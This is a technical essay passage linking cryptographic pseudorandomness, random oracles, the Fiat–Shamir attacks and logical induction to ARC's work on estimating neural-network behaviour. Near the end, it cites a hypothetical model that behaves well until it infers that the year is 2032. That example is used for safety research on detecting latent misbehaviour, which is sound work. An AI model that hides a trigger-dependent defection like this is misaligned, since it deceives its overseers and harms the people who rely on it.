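The definition has to exclude slow tests. If the seed has 100 bits and the output has 200, G can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings. A test that tried every seed would accept all of G's outputs and fewer than one random string in 10³⁰, so its advantage would be almost 1. The output bits are therefore very far from independent, but detecting this with such a test takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

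Blum and Micali instead required that nobody be able to efficiently predict the next bit with a probability noticeably above one half. Their generator uses a prime p and a number g, and repeatedly replaces a secret x with the remainder when gˣ is divided by p. With p = 13, g = 2 and a starting value of 5, the sequence begins 5, 6, 12, 1, 2, 4. The generator outputs 1 when x is at most half of p − 1 and 0 otherwise, which gives 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Computing the next value is easy even if p has hundreds of digits, but recovering the previous one, such as 5 from 6, means solving the discrete logarithm problem, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method on an ordinary computer. Blum and Micali proved that anyone who could predict the bits could also calculate discrete logarithms.

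Yao showed that the two standards are equivalent. Suppose a test has an advantage of 0.1 on outputs of 1,000 bits. Consider strings whose first i bits come from the generator and whose other bits are random. As i goes from 0 to 1,000, the test's probability of outputting 1 changes by 0.1 in total, so it must change by at least 0.0001 at some step. The only difference at that step is whether one bit came from the generator or from a coin, and one can turn the test into a predictor that guesses this bit correctly with probability at least 0.5001.

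Yao's definition explains why it is safe to treat determined bits as random. Suppose that, on some input, an efficient randomized algorithm gives the right answer 90 percent of the time with real coin tosses but only 80 percent with the generator's bits. Running the algorithm on that input would be an efficient test that distinguishes the two with an advantage of 0.1, which the definition rules out.

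The same argument applies to some of the computations that ARC wants to estimate. Suppose a circuit feeds its random input into G and applies an efficient test T to the result. If we presume that G's output bits are independent, our estimate is T's average on random strings. The error is exactly T's advantage, which is provably negligible if G is pseudorandom.

### Hardness that nobody has proved

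That is a strong condition. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved in the 1990s that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to calculate but hard to invert on typical inputs, and nobody has proved that any exist. If P = NP, a fast algorithm could decide whether some seed produces a given string, and no generator would be pseudorandom. Proving that a pseudorandom generator exists would therefore prove that P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow considers P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved, and in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) he advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough, because it would show only that some instances are hard, while a one-way function has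 to be hard to invert on average.

For weaker algorithms, assumptions are sometimes unnecessary. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists a full derandomization of logarithmic space among the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October 2026. Such a derandomization means that any problem a randomized algorithm can solve with very little memory can also be solved by a deterministic algorithm with about as little. Fortnow adds that none of the released results brings us closer to resolving P versus NP.

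The evidence for anything stronger is that many people have looked for fast algorithms and not found them. Inferring hardness from their failure is itself defeasible. Cryptographers presume that a problem is hard until someone finds structure that makes it easy, much as ARC presumes that two quantities are uncorrelated until someone finds a reason for them to be correlated.

### Splitting a function into a simple part and noise

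A pseudorandom generator has no features that an efficient test can detect, but most functions have some. In 2009 Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan proved that one can always separate the detectable features from the rest. Let g be any function whose values lie between 0 and 1, however complicated, and let F be a class of tests with values between −1 and 1. For every tolerance ε there is a function h, also between 0 and 1, such that

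|E[f(x)(g(x) − h(x))]| ≤ ε for every test f in F,

and one can build h from at most a constant times 1/ε² tests in F. So g is the sum of a simple part, h, and a remainder that looks like noise to every test in the class. The theorem is a computational relative of Tao's division of mathematical objects into structured and random-looking parts.

One proof is short enough to give here:

1. Start with h equal to 1/2 everywhere. Its mean squared error as an approximation to g is at most 1/4.
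2. If some test f detects a difference larger than ε, add ε times f to h (or subtract it, if the difference is negative). This lowers the mean squared error by at least ε².
3. Replace any value of h below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1, which can only bring h closer to g. Then look for another test.

Because the error starts at 1/4 or less and can't fall below zero, the process stops after at most 1/(4ε²) corrections. For ε = 0.1 the limit is 25, regardless of g or the number of tests in F.

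The three-input circuit C = (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₂ AND x₃) shows what the two parts look like. Let F consist of the constant 1 and, for each input bit, a test that is +1 if the bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0. For a tolerance of 1/8, a suitable simple part is

h(x) = 3/4 if x₂ = 1, and 0 if x₂ = 0.

The remainder averages zero and is uncorrelated with x₂. Its average product with each of the other two tests is 1/8, which is within the tolerance. The simple part depends only on x₂, the input that both gates share, and its average is 3/8, the exact average of C.

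This is close to a theorem about presuming independence until someone finds a reason not to. Here a reason is a test that detects a difference larger than ε, and each one improves h by a guaranteed amount, so only finitely many can be found.

The theorem also avoids the worst of the multiple-extension problem, in which two extensions of the same set of default rules can contradict each other. Making the corrections in a different order may produce a different simple part, but each test in F gives values within 2ε of each other on any two simple parts that satisfy the theorem.

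The guarantee covers only the tests in F, which someone has to choose. Suppose g outputs 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. Tests that read one bit at a time detect no pattern, so the simple part is 1/2 everywhere and all of g counts as noise, even though a test that compared the two bits would explain g completely. F could contain every efficient test, but nobody knows how to search that set for a test that detects a difference.

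Rare events are a problem here, as they are for squared error. For a one-in-a-million catastrophe, h = 0 satisfies the theorem at any tolerance of 10⁻⁶ or more. At smaller tolerances, the proof may need 250 billion corrections.

A more basic gap for ARC is that the theorem doesn't show how to derive a compact description of g from g's structure, as a mechanistic estimator would need to. It shows only that such a description always exists relative to a class of tests. The proof takes the averages E[f(x)g(x)] as given, and in practice people estimate them by running g on random inputs.

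### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 one of the best-known presumptions of hardness turned out to be false. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment satisfies a k-CNF formula with k = 3. Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It held that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for formulas with n variables. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI published an algorithm that handles clauses of any fixed length k in

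2^(O(n log log n/√(log n)))

steps, apart from a polynomial factor. Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so ETH is false, and so is its stronger form, SETH. A simpler refutation followed within about a month, as Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, noted.

The exponent is only slightly smaller than n. If one ignores the constant hidden in the O and takes logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.97n for a million variables, and still 0.66n for 2¹⁰⁰ variables. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) that a hypothesis from 1990 remains plausible. It implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. They show that many results that relied on ETH still hold under this hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents. Fortnow predicts in Computational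 Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat the programs people already use for such problems.

The refutation does not break any generator in the standard sense. A generator is pseudorandom if no *polynomial-time* test succeeds against it, and the new algorithm takes far longer than polynomial time. The refutation also leaves open whether P equals NP and whether one-way functions exist. The usual generators did not depend on ETH either. The hypothesis was about the hardest formulas, and nobody knew how to build a generator from it even if it was true.

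The refutation does rule out exponential security for some very simple generators. In a design based on a proposal by Oded Goldreich from 2000, each output bit depends on only k of the seed bits, for a fixed k. One can then write "this seed produces this output" as a formula with k variables per clause, in which the n seed bits are the only variables. For any positive constant c, the new algorithm finds a seed that produces the output in fewer than 2ᶜⁿ steps once n is large enough. The same applies to any generator with a circuit of size proportional to n, since each gate adds only one variable to the formula.

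Generators that run in linear time are also affected. Fortnow reports an observation by Bernardo Subercaseaux about multitape Turing machines, a standard model of computation. If such a machine can check a guessed answer in T steps, a machine that doesn't guess can solve the same problem in

2^(O(T(log log T)³/√(log T)))

steps. Someone who guesses the seed of a linear-time generator can check it in linear time, so a test exists that recognizes the generator's outputs in slightly subexponential time.

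This argument fails if the generator takes slightly more steps. At n log n steps, the bound exceeds 2ⁿ, the number of possible seeds, so trying every seed is faster. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same limit for certain network problems, whose natural translations into formulas use about n log n variables. A formula describing encryption by a standard cipher with a 128-bit key has thousands of variables, so the new algorithm is no better than guessing the key.

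A later result affects generators that rely on the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, in which points on a curve replace the powers of g. kjfriedo reports in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* that researchers in Bochum built on the refutation to solve this problem over a b-bit prime field in an expected 2^(O(b/(log b)^(1/4))) steps, where the best general methods had needed exponential time. Elliptic-curve versions of Blum and Micali's generator can therefore no longer be considered exponentially secure, though they may still resist polynomial-time tests. The original version, which works modulo a prime, was never exponentially secure, because subexponential algorithms for ordinary discrete logarithms have existed since the 1970s.

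The Bochum bound gives no practical attack by itself. Ignoring the constant again, the formula gives about 2¹⁵² steps for P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, while older methods take about 2¹²⁸. In early December the US National Security Agency announced recent discoveries that affect some cryptography in use. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, identifies the affected cryptography as elliptic curves. No public paper explains what has happened to P-256, as int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) notes, so the public cannot tell whether the refutation played any part.

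Another presumption failed in November 2026. Learning with errors (LWE) is the problem of recovering a secret from many linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small random errors. Cryptographers presume that these equations look random to anyone who doesn't know the secret, even with a quantum computer. To save space, standards bodies chose versions with extra algebraic structure, called RingLWE and ModuleLWE. An AI system at Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that solves these versions in slightly more than polynomial time, though hidden constants make it impractical. Aaronson (2026) notes in *Now It Can Be Told* that generic LWE, which lacks the extra structure, apparently has not been broken, and recalls asking at the time why anyone would risk adding it.

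People had worried about the cause of that failure beforehand. ETH is a less comforting case, because decades of failed attempts to refute it had made it look safe. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) lists it with SETH and a conjecture about finding three numbers that sum to zero, all of which were refuted within a few weeks, and cites this as a reason to look for lower bounds that depend on no hypothesis. Failing to find a reason to doubt a hypothesis is weaker evidence that none exists when better searchers are about to arrive. The same applies to ARC's presumptions about what goes on inside a network.

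### The random oracle model

Pseudorandom generators keep their seed secret. A hash function has no secret. It turns a message of any length into a short string, 256 bits in the case of the standard function SHA-256, and anyone can run its code. Still, designers of cryptographic protocols would like to treat its outputs as random. In 1993 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway turned what had been an informal habit into a method:

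1. Imagine a public random oracle, a black box that answers each new query with a fresh random string and repeats its answer if anyone asks the same thing again.
2. Design a protocol in which everyone, including the attacker, can query the oracle, and prove that it is secure.
3. Replace the oracle with a real hash function.

The proofs are often easy, because the oracle's answer to one query is independent of all its other answers. Suppose Alice wants to commit to a coin toss without revealing it. She picks a random 256-bit string r and publishes H(r, toss), where H is the oracle. Unless Bob queries the oracle with the right r, he learns nothing about the toss from the published string. His chance of finding r in q queries is at most q/2²⁵⁶, or 2⁻¹⁷⁶ for 2⁸⁰ queries. When Alice later reveals r and the toss, Bob can check them with a single query.

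The random oracle model applies the presumption of independence to every pair of inputs. This presumption is false of any real hash function. A random function from 256-bit strings to 256-bit strings would take 256 × 2²⁵⁶ bits to write down, while the code for SHA-256 fits on a few pages. Bellare and Rogaway presented replacing the oracle with a real hash function as a heuristic, to be used with well-designed hash functions in protocols that are unrelated to the hash function's internal workings.

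Sometimes the last step fails in ordinary use. Suppose a website and its customer share a secret key, and the customer authenticates each request by attaching the tag H(key, request). If H were a random oracle, someone without the key could only guess the tag for a new request, and each guess would succeed with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. But SHA-256 reads its input block by block and outputs its entire internal state after the last block. An attacker who sees one tag can load it as the state, feed in further blocks, and obtain a valid tag for a longer request without knowing the key. In 2009 Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo showed that the photo site Flickr, which used an older hash function with the same design, was open to this attack.

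The cause is that the hash of a message and the hash of its extension are related through the state. A common repair hashes the result a second time with the key, and the newer standard SHA-3 keeps part of its state hidden. In 2005 Jean-Sébastien Coron and colleagues proved that certain small changes to the block-by-block design make it behave like a random oracle in a wide range of protocols, if the step that processes a single block is ideal. The proof still assumes an ideal component, but a smaller one than the whole hash function.

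### A protocol that no hash function can make secure

In 1998 Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi proved that no hash function can safely replace a random oracle in every scheme. They constructed a signature scheme that is secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function.

The construction adds a trapdoor to any secure signature scheme. Before signing a message M, the signer runs M as a program, with M as the input, and compares the result with H(M). If they match, the signer reveals the secret key. Otherwise the signer signs as usual.

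With a random oracle, the trapdoor is harmless. Choosing M fixes the program's result, and the oracle's answer is a fresh random string that matches it with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. Choosing M more cleverly doesn't help, because changing even one letter of the program produces a new query and a new random answer.

With a real hash function, the attacker submits the hash function's own code as M. Running this code on M gives H(M) by definition, so the signer reveals the key. It doesn't matter which hash function the designer picked. (The full construction has to deal with hash functions that take longer to run than the signer can afford. Canetti and colleagues solved this by letting the attacker attach a short proof of the program's result, which is quick to check.)

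Defenders of the method pointed out that nobody would build such a scheme. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi disagreed about what their result meant for practice and wrote separate conclusions. But their theorem shows that no hash function can replace a random oracle in all protocols, so anyone justifying the method has to refer to the protocol.

### Fiat–Shamir

The argument that counterexamples were always contrived became weaker in 2025. It had mattered most for the Fiat–Shamir transform, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir invented in 1986 to remove the interaction from interactive proofs. In many such proofs, the prover makes a claim, the verifier replies with a random challenge, and the prover must answer it correctly. The transform lets the prover work alone by using the hash of everything written so far as the challenge. This is sound if the hash function is a random oracle, because the prover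 can't know the challenge before committing to the claim.

Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov broke it for a standard proof system, used in practice, for proving that a large computation produced a certain output. Such systems test a claim by comparing two polynomials at a random point, called the challenge. If the claim is false, the polynomials differ, and two different polynomials of degree 3, say, agree at no more than three points. With 2¹²⁸ possible challenges, a cheat would almost certainly get caught. But someone who knew the challenge beforehand could choose a false polynomial that agrees with the true one at that point.

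Hashing should prevent this, because changing the polynomial changes the challenge. Khovratovich and colleagues got around it by choosing to prove things about a computation that contains the hash function. The computation can therefore compute what the challenge will be and set its own values so that a false claim passes at that point. For every hash function, they showed how to construct a computation for which a cheating prover can produce a convincing proof of a false result.

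They also showed that one can take any program and any desired output, rewrite the program without changing what it does, and then "prove" that the rewritten version gives that output. The safety of the proof therefore depends on how a program is written, not only on what it does. This is related to ARC's worry about obfuscated networks.

As in 1998, the attacker gets the hash function's own code into a part of the protocol that was supposed to be unrelated to it. But in 1998 the designers had to add a strange trapdoor to allow this, whereas a system for proving things about arbitrary computations naturally accepts computations that calculate a hash. An obvious defence is to choose a hash function too complex for the permitted computations to evaluate.

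### A false assumption that works

Despite this record, cryptographers have relied on the random oracle model since 1993. Widely used signature schemes, including RSA-PSS and Schnorr, have security proofs that assume it. This precedent is encouraging for ARC in one way, because it shows that an independence assumption known to be false in general can still give reliable answers for decades in the cases people care about.

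The failures also fit ARC's expectation that whenever the presumption of independence fails, someone can explain why. Attackers could forge Flickr's tags because the hash function chains its state. The other two attacks worked because the hash function's code appeared where the security proof had assumed it couldn't matter. In each case a few sentences explain the correlation, and a designer who knows the explanation can repair the protocol or avoid the danger.

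But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because cryptographers demonstrate a weakness by finding an attack, and an attack already explains what went wrong. If a protocol were insecure but nobody could explain why, it would still look secure. The record of known failures therefore supports the claim that many failures have short explanations, but it can't show that all of them do.

No one has found a general theory of when a hash function can safely replace a random oracle. Canetti and colleagues proposed correlation intractability as a precise substitute for part of what a random oracle provides. It requires that, for any relation between inputs and outputs that a random function would almost never satisfy, nobody can find an input x for which x and H(x) satisfy it. Their counterexample shows that no hash function can achieve this for every relation, because an attacker can always satisfy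 the relation "the output is what the program x gives when run on x". Twenty years later, researchers achieved it for restricted relations. In 2019 Chris Peikert and Sina Shiehian constructed hash functions that make Fiat–Shamir provably sound for certain protocols, assuming only that generic LWE, the version that survived November 2026, is hard. For most protocols in use, people still prove security with a random oracle and then rely on experience and on public attempts to break the result.

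ARC would find it hard to rely on experience in the same way. Cryptographers design hash functions to have as little usable structure as possible, and when a protocol and a hash function interact badly, they can replace either one. A trained network is useful because of the structure it acquired in training, and nobody can choose a version without the inconvenient correlations. People also usually discover that a protocol is broken when someone exploits it, whereas an estimate of a catastrophe's probability may be wrong by a factor of a trillion with no sign of the error until the catastrophe happens.

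## Logical induction as a theory of uncertainty about computations

The output of a pseudorandom generator looks random only to someone with limited computing power. Ordinary probability theory doesn't account for such limits. Suppose someone knows which program a computer is running but not what it will print. If they don't know the input, they can look for evidence about it and use Bayes's theorem to revise their probabilities. But they may also know the input and be uncertain only because they haven't finished the calculation, for example if the program prints whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) proposed a theory of this second kind of uncertainty, called logical uncertainty.

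Probability theory can't describe uncertainty about computations because its laws require B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain about the digit. One can apply the law only after somebody proves the implication, but that leaves open what to believe before then.

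### A market in logical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market in which every sentence of a formal language has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day a reasoner posts a price for every sentence and must buy or sell shares at that price. A price of 75 cents means the reasoner assigns the sentence a probability of 75 percent. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction publishes theorems. By day n, for instance, it might have published every sentence with a proof of at most n characters.

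A trader is an algorithm that decides what to buy and sell each day. Its holdings on a given day have one value for each way of labelling the sentences true or false that is consistent with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. A sequence of prices meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no trader whose running time on day n is polynomial in n exploits the market.

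Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader has risked $4.50 by then and gains 50 cents every day after that. A trader can also profit from sentences that never appear as theorems. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem, but neither A nor B has a proof. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5, but they are worth at least $10 under any assignment of true and false that makes "A or B" true.

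The criterion relaxes the standard in an older argument. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by showing that a bookmaker can extract money from anyone who breaks them. But knowing a logical fact that the victim doesn't may be enough for the bookmaker to do this, so a person could be safe only by knowing all of logic. Garrabrant and colleagues restrict the bookmaker to polynomial time, much as Yao restricted the tests that a pseudorandom generator has to pass.

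### Finding the prices

Setting the prices is difficult because the traders' orders depend on them. For example, a trader might buy the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" whenever its price is below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, so there is no price at which the trader does neither. Traders' orders must therefore change continuously with prices, which ensures that a trader that buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between.

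On day n, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Take the first n traders from a list of all the polynomial-time traders.
2. Give them budgets and combine their orders, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.
3. Find prices at which the combined orders can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The proof uses a rule that raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the combined trader would buy, lowers it by the number the trader would sell, and keeps it between 0 and 1. This rule is continuous, so the theorem implies that it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only sentences that already cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it can't gain. The algorithm then searches for fractions that approximate those prices closely enough.

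For example, suppose that only the first two traders care about some sentence. At a price of p, the first orders 0.8 − p shares and the second 0.2 − p. The combined order is

(0.8 − p)/2 + (0.2 − p)/4,

which is zero at p = 0.6. The algorithm splits each trader into copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and half of the trader's weight goes to the $1 copy. If the second trader loses $1, that copy drops out. The trader's weight falls from 1/4 to 1/8, and the price moves to 0.68. The price therefore depends more on traders that have avoided losses.

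No trader can exploit these prices. The combined trader's total gain can't exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1, and the budgets limit its total losses to $2. If any one trader on the list could gain without limit, its weighted share would eventually outweigh those losses and push the combined gain above the $1 maximum.

### What the criterion implies

Many results follow from the same idea, which *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states informally: if the prices failed to reflect a pattern that a polynomial-time method could find, a trader could use the pattern to make money.

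For example, every price must converge. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. In the limit, the prices also satisfy the laws of probability, and every theorem has a price of $1.

Prices can also reflect a pattern long before anyone could check it. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. Running the program on input n would prove that it outputs one of these numbers for that input, but this may take far more than n days. Yet the price on day n of the statement about input n approaches $1 as n grows. Otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying underpriced statements and waiting for the program to finish. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa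 Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

The prices are also well calibrated. Of the statements priced at about 80 cents on their day, about 80 percent are true, provided that this percentage settles down. It may not settle if, for example, statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and an unpredictable digit determines whether a whole group is true or false. Each statement should then be priced at 50 cents, but the latest group always makes up about 90 percent of the statements so far, so the proportion of true statements keeps swinging.

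The digits of π illustrate the case where there is no pattern to find. Let the nth statement be that the digit of π in position 10ⁿ is a 7. The positions have to grow quickly because a trader has time to calculate the nth digit of π by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues use positions that grow much faster than these. Suppose that a tenth of the digits in these positions are 7s, and that no efficient trader can pick out days when 7s are more or less common.

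If the price on day n stayed at 15 cents, a trader could sell shares and pay out on only a tenth of them, gaining an average of 5 cents per share. If it stayed at 5 cents, a trader could buy shares and gain just as much. The trader can limit its risk by keeping stakes small and waiting for earlier bets to settle. The price of the nth statement on day n must therefore approach 10 cents. Once the deductive process has established the digit, the price of that statement moves to $0 or $1.

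This makes precise what Winer means by the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power. It depends on the unproved assumption that nobody can predict the digits efficiently, just as cryptographers' presumptions depend on unproved assumptions.

Logical inductors also have a property similar to iterated estimation, which ARC requires. If traders could tell that a price was going to rise, they would buy now, so today's price approaches today's estimate of the price on any given later day. Iterated estimation has the same form, with a larger set of arguments in place of a later day.

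### Ten properties from one requirement

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have only two, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten others follow. Researchers in nonmonotonic logic never had a single requirement that implied so many of the other properties they wanted. ARC didn't have one in 2022 either, and chose its list of desired properties largely by intuition.

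The algorithm lacks some of the remaining properties. One of these, which Haim Gaifman proposed, is that a reasoner's confidence in a general law should approach certainty as the reasoner sees more and more of the law's instances, eventually seeing every one. No computable method can have this property and also have prices that are logically consistent in the limit.

The theory is still in use. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, presents it as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty. His example is a program that can read another program's code and has to judge, before it can prove the answer, whether the other program will cooperate.

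This success counts against the view that revisable reasoning can't be formalized, since a logical inductor constantly revises its probabilities. It supports ARC only indirectly, because a logical inductor doesn't do what ARC needs.

### Why ARC needs something else

The guarantees hold only in the limit. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we replace its prices for the first trillion days with nonsense. But a network with 100 input bits has only 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, so a finite list of facts determines its average output. The theory implies that the prices of these facts will eventually be right, but not how soon.

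No program can calculate how soon the price of a provable sentence will come within a given margin of $1, because such a program would let us decide whether any sentence is provable, which no algorithm can do in general. For any sentence and any margin, the program would give a day after which the price would be within that margin of $1 if the sentence were provable. We could then search for a proof while checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether the price was ever outside the margin after the given day. One of these searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence converges to less than $1. ARC's matching sampling principle, by contrast, sets a limit on the error at every computing budget.

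The algorithm is also far too slow to use. To set each day's prices, it goes through possible price lists one by one, checking each against every way of labelling the relevant sentences true or false. Just 100 sentences have about 10³⁰ labellings. Users also can't direct its computation towards a particular question. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "ultimately impractical".

Even a fast logical inductor couldn't take an explanation of a particular computation as input. Its only outside information is a stream of theorems, and advice about which correlations to track in a network isn't a theorem. Christiano and colleagues raised this point in 2022, writing that systems of this kind wouldn't revise the probability of the twin prime conjecture in response to the heuristic argument for it. The systems would eventually learn to rely on such arguments, but only after the arguments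 had made good predictions.

A trader in the market might use a heuristic estimator to bet on how many twin primes there are in various ranges. If it kept winning, prices would come to reflect its estimates. The market would then contain a good heuristic estimator as one program among countless others, but the theory wouldn't explain how the estimator worked. Christiano and colleagues say much the same about a neural network trained to predict which mathematical statements are true. Such a network might become a good heuristic estimator, but they want to understand what it learns rather than how it learns. They see themselves as in the same position as these systems, having noticed that a type of argument often predicts well and trying to work out its rules.

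They do think that theories of inductive reasoning could help clarify the standards for judging an estimator. But the two approaches can disagree even in the limit. The heuristic argument gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1, although a new argument could still lower that probability. A logical inductor's price for the conjecture would converge to $1 only if the conjecture were provable from its axioms.

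This caution also makes logical induction unsuitable for testing ARC's idea that everything surprising happens for a reason. Christiano and colleagues want an estimator that gives every true statement a positive probability after considering all the relevant arguments. In the limit, a logical inductor meets this requirement trivially, because it gives a positive probability to every sentence consistent with its axioms, whether or not there is a reason for the sentence to be true.

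ARC's *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* attributes the difference to induction. A logical inductor gives more weight to algorithms that have done well so far, whereas ARC wants estimates deduced from arguments about the quantity itself. In Hilton's example, a model behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. A trader that always bet on good behaviour would win on every earlier input, and traders that bet against it would lose their budgets. Unless another trader had analysed the model, the price of a bet on good behaviour could be close to $1 for the first input on which the model misbehaves.

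### Later work

In 2024 there was little other work on deductive estimation. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes Tao's 2012 discussion of the presumption of independence as perhaps the closest to ARC's work. Researchers have extended the inductive approach in other directions.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) applies similar ideas to decisions, which logical induction leaves out. Its agent repeatedly chooses among options and receives a reward. If an efficient method can identify an option at each step and show that it is worth at least some amount, then the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those amounts. As with logical induction, the guarantee holds only in the limit.

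*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) considers sentences that no finite check can settle. One of its examples amounts to the claim that there is a largest whole number. This is false, but it holds within every finite range. The numbers from 1 to 1,000, for example, have a largest member, so checking longer ranges would never show that the claim is false. ARC's questions are easier in this respect, because running a network on every possible input would settle them.
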